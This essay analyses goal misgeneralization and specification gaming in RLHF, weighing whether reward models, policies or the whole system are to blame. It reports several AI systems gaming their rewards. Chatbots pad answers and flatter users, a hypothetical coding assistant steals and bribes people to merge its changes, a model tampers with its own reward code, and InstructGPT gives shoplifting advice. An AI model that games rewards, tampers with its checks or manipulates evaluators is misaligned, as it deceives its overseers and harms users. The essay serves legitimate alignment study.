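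A compromise is to start each round from a point between the previous starting policy and the trained one. This improved results on average, but it didn't recover the runs that had overoptimized most, and it did worse than a full restart. A larger reward model narrowed the difference. Restarting removes the bad behaviour along with any useful behaviour the policy has since learned, which developers then have to train again.

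## Whether the failure belongs to the reward model, the policy or the whole system

A developer who corrects a reward model and then retrains the policy has changed both, so a successful repair doesn't show which one was at fault. The answer also depends on how goal misgeneralization is defined. Two papers from 2022 define it differently, and the same wordy chatbot can be a case of it under one definition but not the other.

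### Two formal criteria

Langosco and colleagues wrote their definition for reinforcement learning. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in situations unlike those in training, it acts in a goal-directed way but gets a low reward from the function that trained it. To decide whether behaviour is goal-directed, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is a sequence of situations and actions:

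p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

For each of many possible rewards R, the agent formula multiplies the probability that something pursuing R would produce τ by the prior plausibility of R, η(R). The device formula does the same for fixed rules of behaviour that have no objective. A policy counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger on average than the device formula's result.

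Langosco and colleagues checked this in a small grid where the goal could be any open square. One policy kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and its path was millions of times more probable under the agent formula than under the device formula. Another policy had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation gave it a 7 percent chance of being an agent. The sums become intractable in large environments, so the formulas are not a practical test for a chatbot.

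The low-reward condition separates goal misgeneralization from misspecification, in which the training reward itself is wrong and the unintended behaviour scores highly on it. A chatbot that pads its answers because the reward model overrates length is therefore a case of misspecification.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define a low reward. The missing definition matters more for a learned reward than for a game, because comparisons fix a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A score of 4 is therefore high or low only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

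Shah and colleagues don't restrict their definition to reinforcement learning. It requires that the training feedback was correct and that, in the new situation, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. "Capable" means that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some extra training, would get the model to do the task. They call this account of capability provisional. Langosco and colleagues don't require this capability, so they could count a policy that was unable to do the intended task.

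A policy can learn the wrong goal even when correct feedback distinguishes it from the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had been rewarded for apples but never for shields, so its training rewards distinguished the two goals, but a policy that overvalued shields still did well enough during training. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

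### Whether a reward model can have a goal

Shah and colleagues define a learning system as anything that training selects to turn inputs into outputs. This definition covers reward models, and Shah and colleagues apply it to image classifiers, which are similar networks. One classifier for skin lesions was more likely to label a picture malignant if it contained a ruler. Another, trained on wolves photographed in snow and on huskies, learned to detect snow. Shah and colleagues say these classifiers have the misgeneralized goals of detecting rulers and detecting snow. By the same reasoning, a reward model that overrates padding has the goal of detecting long answers.

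One reply is that a scorer never acts, so it can only make prediction errors. It doesn't choose which answers it receives or make them longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this view of the critic in PPO and similar methods, describing it as "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The paper counts a critic that is still learning as an agent, but the critic's only objective is to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. So even under this definition, the critic aims only to predict reward accurately, not to encourage any particular behaviour.

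Langosco and colleagues give another reason for caution. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward being pursued. They find the two hard to separate in supervised learning, which is how reward models are usually trained. For example, the scores of a reward model that overrates padding can be described equally well as a failure to recognize quality or as a success at detecting length.

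The reply is therefore convincing for a reward model that only supplies training scores. It is less clearly convincing for best-of-n, where the highest score determines which answer the user reads, although the reward model still only returns numbers. In both cases, a reward model can cause the failure without having goals, just as a faulty speedometer can cause a driver to speed.

### The argument for blaming the reward model

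The argument has three premises:

1. Training made high-scoring answers more likely.
2. The policy learned to write high-scoring answers.
3. The reward model gave long answers higher scores than they deserved.

If all three are true, the policy learned what its training rewarded, and the error was in the scores. Correcting the scores should then correct the policy. In the earlier example with four possible answers, changing one wrong score raised the share of right answers under strong optimization from 19 to 93 percent.

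The second premise sometimes fails, because a policy's habits can extend beyond what its reward favoured. The CoinRun agent ran past the wall to which its critic assigned a high value, and ChatGPT mentioned goblins in answers where the playful personality's reward never applied.

The third premise depends on what score an answer deserves. If annotators like long answers for their own sake, the error is theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that learned from feedback became more persuasive to their evaluators but did not answer correctly more often. A reward model that predicted those evaluators perfectly would also have rewarded persuasiveness. There may also be no single right score. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that one number is a crude measure when a task allows several valid trade-offs, such as between concision and completeness.

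A defender of the reward model could add that it was accurate on the answers it was trained on. Its errors mattered only after optimization had made unfamiliar answers common, and lighter optimization against the same scores improved the policy. On this view, the fault lies in using the reward model on answers too different from its training data. But developers build reward models to train policies, and they know that training will change the answers, so judging the changed answers accurately is part of the reward model's purpose. This defence therefore mostly shifts the blame to the people who chose the comparisons and the amount of optimization.

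### The argument for blaming the policy

After release, the policy usually produces all the behaviour, so a wrong goal, in the behavioural sense, must be a property of the policy. The rewards also don't fully determine that goal, since a policy can learn a wrong goal even from correct rewards.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly holds that examining the trained model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned on specific inputs. That seems right. To find out whether a chatbot flatters people, one has to read what it writes, and a reward model's scores can't replace this.

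However, finding the goal in the policy doesn't explain how it got there. Suppose developers delete a wordy policy and train a new one against the same reward model, and the new policy becomes wordy too. Both policies had the habit in their parameters, but a shared cause outside them, such as the reward model, produced it.

Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency also undermines the argument. In their example, if someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They treat trained policies the same way, since a policy with fixed parameters generally doesn't adapt when the consequences of its actions change, whereas training under the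 new consequences would have produced a different policy.

By this standard, a chatbot that keeps padding its answers after users have stopped reading them is not an agent, but the process that trained it may be. For simple habits like this, any agent is more likely to be a system that includes the reward model than the policy alone. A chatbot that reads about its grader in a prompt and changes its answers accordingly comes closer to being an agent itself.

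### The argument for blaming the whole system

This argument treats RLHF as a single learner and the reward model's scores as an intermediate calculation. Shah and colleagues' definition then applies to the whole system. If the comparisons were correct, and the system produced long answers when it could have produced concise, useful ones, it misgeneralized its goal, even though the reward model's scores were wrong.

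Shah and colleagues give an example with the same structure. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, after seeing her past choices. It assumes she scores each flight by adding up weights for cost, stops and night flying, and it searches for weights that explain those choices. Alice's real weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant settles on +1, −5 and +2. The table shows one of the trips it learned from and an invented new trip.

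| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Past trip: nonstop, night, cost 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Past trip: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past trip: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New trip: nonstop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New trip: nonstop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

On the past trip, Alice and the assistant rank the same flight first, because Alice dislikes stops and the assistant's learned reward penalizes them. On the new trip, the assistant books the expensive night flight. Its learned reward is wrong, but Alice's choices were correct, and Shah and colleagues classify the failure as goal misgeneralization.

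The flight-booking assistant is simpler than RLHF because it always books the flight with the highest score. RLHF trains a separate policy, which can add errors of its own. DPO is closer to the assistant because its reward and its policy are one network.

#### Whether two networks can form one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers some formal support for treating the parts as one agent. It analyses an actor and a critic that face a single decision. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward, and the critic tries to predict the actual reward. Neither has the actual reward as its objective. The paper proves that a simpler model, with one agent that maximizes the actual reward, makes the same predictions about the system, including how it responds to a specified range of interventions. This explains why the pair as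 a whole has an incentive to influence its surroundings, even though a standard analysis of each part finds none.

The result doesn't transfer fully to a chatbot. In the proof, the critic's predictions keep up with the actual reward. But if people came to prefer shorter answers, a frozen reward model's scores would stay the same until developers collected new labels. The agent in the proof also pursues the true reward, while the RLHF system we are trying to explain pursues something else. The proof therefore shows that two networks can form one agent, but not that the pair in RLHF is an agent with the goal of writing at length.

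Some faults arise only from the interaction between the reward model and the policy. Casper and colleagues warn that if developers collect fresh labels on the policy's own answers, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, and features that it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing varied alternatives, annotators have nothing to compare the overrated answers with, so the error becomes hard to correct.

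A learner can also create the unfamiliar situations in which it fails. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learns continuously and is rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. At first the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster always earns more reward. When it becomes skilled, it chops down almost every tree, and its reward stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave more standing. That agent recovered because its reward was correct and fell when the trees ran out. A frozen reward model that overrates long answers would keep rewarding them.

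#### Objections to blaming the whole

The argument holds only if the comparisons are correct, and real annotators have biases. If annotators themselves favour longer answers or answers that agree with the user, a system that does the same has correctly learned the preferences in its training data.

Blaming the whole system is also less useful for repairs, since it doesn't identify a part to change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends separating specification failures from generalization failures because their technical solutions tend to look very different. It adds that the two kinds of failure often interact and amplify each other.

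### What counts as the design objective

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes its behaviour. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization.

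For a wordy chatbot whose padded answers score highly, the verdict depends on what one takes the design objective to be.

| Design objective | Annotators judged correctly | Annotators favoured length |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' intention | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| The annotators' choices | Goal misgeneralization | Specification gaming |
| The reward model's scores | Specification gaming | Specification gaming |

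The developers' intention is a poor candidate for the specification. It would make the ideal and design specifications identical, so specification gaming would be impossible by definition, even if the developers had told annotators to pick the longer answer every time. It also doesn't fit Shah and colleagues' wording, since nobody can train a network on an intention.

The other two candidates fit different systems. Developers use the scores to build the policy, and they use the annotators' choices to build the reward model and policy together. Someone who blames the reward model and someone who blames the whole system can therefore agree on every fact about a wordy chatbot and disagree only about whether the system includes the reward model.

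Some cases involve both kinds of failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an Anthropic model that learned to flatter and later tampered with its own reward code. The flattery exploited a flawed specification, and the tampering generalized from the flattery. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also notes that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from it.

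### The dispute over outer and inner misalignment

Researchers often call a wrong reward an "outer" alignment failure and a policy that departs from its reward an "inner" one. The case against sorting failures this way is strong, and another of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical examples helps explain it.

In one hypothetical example, a coding assistant is trained with RLHF. Programmers compare the changes it proposes to a codebase, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the programmers merge the good changes. The assistant acquires the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. For a long time, the best way to do this is to write useful code, but eventually the assistant steals money and bribes people to click.

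Shah and colleagues present the assistant's bribery as goal misgeneralization, but whether that is right depends on what reward a bribed click would have earned. If the objective was useful code, as judged by an honest programmer, the bribe would not be rewarded and the failure is inner. If the objective was whatever leads a programmer to approve the change, the bribe would be rewarded and the failure is outer. Both objectives give the same reward to everything the assistant did in training, so we can't tell from the training record which one is correct. This ambiguity doesn't arise in CoinRun because a program defines the reward wherever the coin is.

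The failure can be classified using only the feedback that people actually gave, without imagining other rewards. It is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the policy generalized badly. But this requires a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful code, the programmers gave it throughout. If it means rewarding useful code only when the assistant wrote it for the right reasons, their feedback may have been bad from the day the assistant began to aim at the button. There is also no obvious number of mislabelled comparisons at which an inner failure becomes an outer one.

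The distinction may be more useful for planning than for diagnosing past failures. Developers can decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides it, and then search for situations in which the policy still behaves badly, all without having to assign a past failure to one category.

#### Ngo's causal account

In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo proposes a different way to keep the distinction. He starts with Langosco and colleagues' behavioural test, which checks whether the bad behaviour would score highly on the original reward. He thinks this works when the new situation resembles training. When the two are very different, the answer may depend on which of many reasonable ways to extend the original reward a person chooses.

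He therefore asks how much of the behaviour was caused by the rewards the policy received in training and how much by its inductive biases, meaning the tendencies of the network and training method to generalize in some ways rather than others. Both contribute to everything a policy does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few training examples would have been enough, and clearly inner if the policy would have gone wrong under almost any rewards.

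On this account, wordiness is mainly an outer failure when a modest change to the rewards shortens the answers, as balancing the comparisons did on one of the datasets tested in 2023. CoinRun is harder to classify. No reward in its training was wrong, which suggests an inner failure. Yet putting the coin in random places in 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the problem. That counts as a small change to the rewards only if "the rewards" includes the situations in which the agent receives them.

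Ngo accepts that his boundary moves as methods improve. If developers learn to reward a network for its internal activity as well as its output, they could prevent more failures by changing the rewards, so more failures would count as outer. He regards this as an advantage because it makes those failures easier to fix.

#### The view that failures to generalize are always outer

John Wentworth argues the opposite about CoinRun in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). If training finds the policy with the highest possible reward in the training environment, and that policy behaves badly after release, then high reward in that environment was not a good enough stand-in for what the designers wanted, which is an outer failure. An inner failure can occur only if the optimization was imperfect and training didn't find the highest-reward policy. Running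 to the right was optimal in CoinRun's training levels, so on this view the failure came from the levels.

A commenter objected that this makes nearly every failure after release an outer failure, since no training environment matches the world exactly. Wentworth replied that choosing a training procedure that generalizes well is part of the outer problem. He later added that much of the disagreement was about definitions, because his critics had counted errors of generalization as inner failures from the start.

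He restates his argument in both sides' terms, saying that a good objective, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee an aligned system. This claim is less provocative than the title but more useful for RLHF, where a reward model can be wrong, a policy can generalize badly from correct scores, and training can stop short of the best policy. Full optimization helps only if the objective is good, because it would make matters worse if the scores were wrong.

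### Scoring the policy's behaviour again

One of these tests is easy to carry out with a frozen reward model, because the model can still score answers that didn't exist when the annotators were working. Developers could take bad answers from the released policy, pair each with a better answer to the same prompt, and compare the scores. If the bad answer scores higher, the reward model rewards the habit, and Langosco and colleagues' criterion points to misspecification. If it scores lower, the policy has departed from its reward.

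A low score isn't enough to show that a policy has a wrong goal, because an incompetent policy also scores badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) deals with this by also scoring policies on a proxy that wasn't used to train them. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, and the researchers gave the policies a point for reaching the corner, wherever the cheese was. In another, they gave a point for reaching a dish. The policies that did badly at the real task were still capable enough to pursue the proxy, which supports a diagnosis of goal misgeneralization. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to score its answers by length alone.

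The test has a serious limit, because its result can depend on scores that the reward model never gave in training and that had no influence on the policy. Suppose that a policy trained only on English prompts flatters people who write in Finnish, and that the frozen reward model scores this flattery highly. The test attributes the flattery to the reward model. A second reward model might match the first on every answer scored in training but give flattery in Finnish a low score. With the same random choices, training against it would have followed the same course and produced the same policy, but the test would attribute the flattery to the policy.

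The result is still some evidence, because a reward model that favours flattery in Finnish probably favoured it in English too, where its scores did affect training. But developers can check that directly by looking at the answers the policy wrote during training and their scores, as OpenAI did for the goblins.

The goblin case also shows how scoring a behaviour again after training could mislead. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward signal only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions. If it now applied the signal to an ordinary answer that mentioned a goblin, the score might well be high, but that wouldn't mean the signal had rewarded goblins in ordinary answers during training.

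### Four cases compared

The missing facts matter most in the case of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. GPT-3, the earlier model it was developed from, only continued the prompt with more questions.

Shah and colleagues offer this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that training contained few harmful questions. If so, the model would have earned almost the same rewards whether its goal was "give an informative answer" or "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful", and it could have learned the simpler goal from correct feedback.

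Shah and colleagues also give a reason for doubt. During training, OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so the labellers might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, and the model would then have learned what they rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, with some labellers favouring them and others not. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case remains unclear.

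The table covers the same questions for all four cases. The goblin case has two rows because the reward signal applied to only some of the answers.

| Case | Was the original feedback correct? | Did the training reward favour the behaviour? | Did the policy meet such cases in training? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy answers | Partly, since some annotators favour length | Usually | Yes | The comparisons and the reward model |
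| Goblins with the Nerdy personality | Unknown | Yes, in 76.2% of audited datasets | Yes | The reward signal |
| Goblins in other answers | Unknown | The Nerdy signal didn't apply | Yes, without that signal | The policy's generalization, and perhaps imitation |
| CoinRun | Yes | No | No, the coin was always at the end | The policy's generalization from uniform levels |
| InstructGPT's shoplifting advice | Unclear | Unknown | Probably seldom | Undetermined |

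Scoring InstructGPT's answer again would supply only part of the missing evidence. If the frozen reward model scored the advice higher than a refusal, it might have learned this from labellers who preferred such advice, or it might have extended a preference for informative answers to questions the labellers had hardly seen. Only the original comparisons could show which explanation is right. If the reward model scored the refusal higher, the next step would be to check whether the policy's training had included enough harmful questions for those scores to affect its behaviour.
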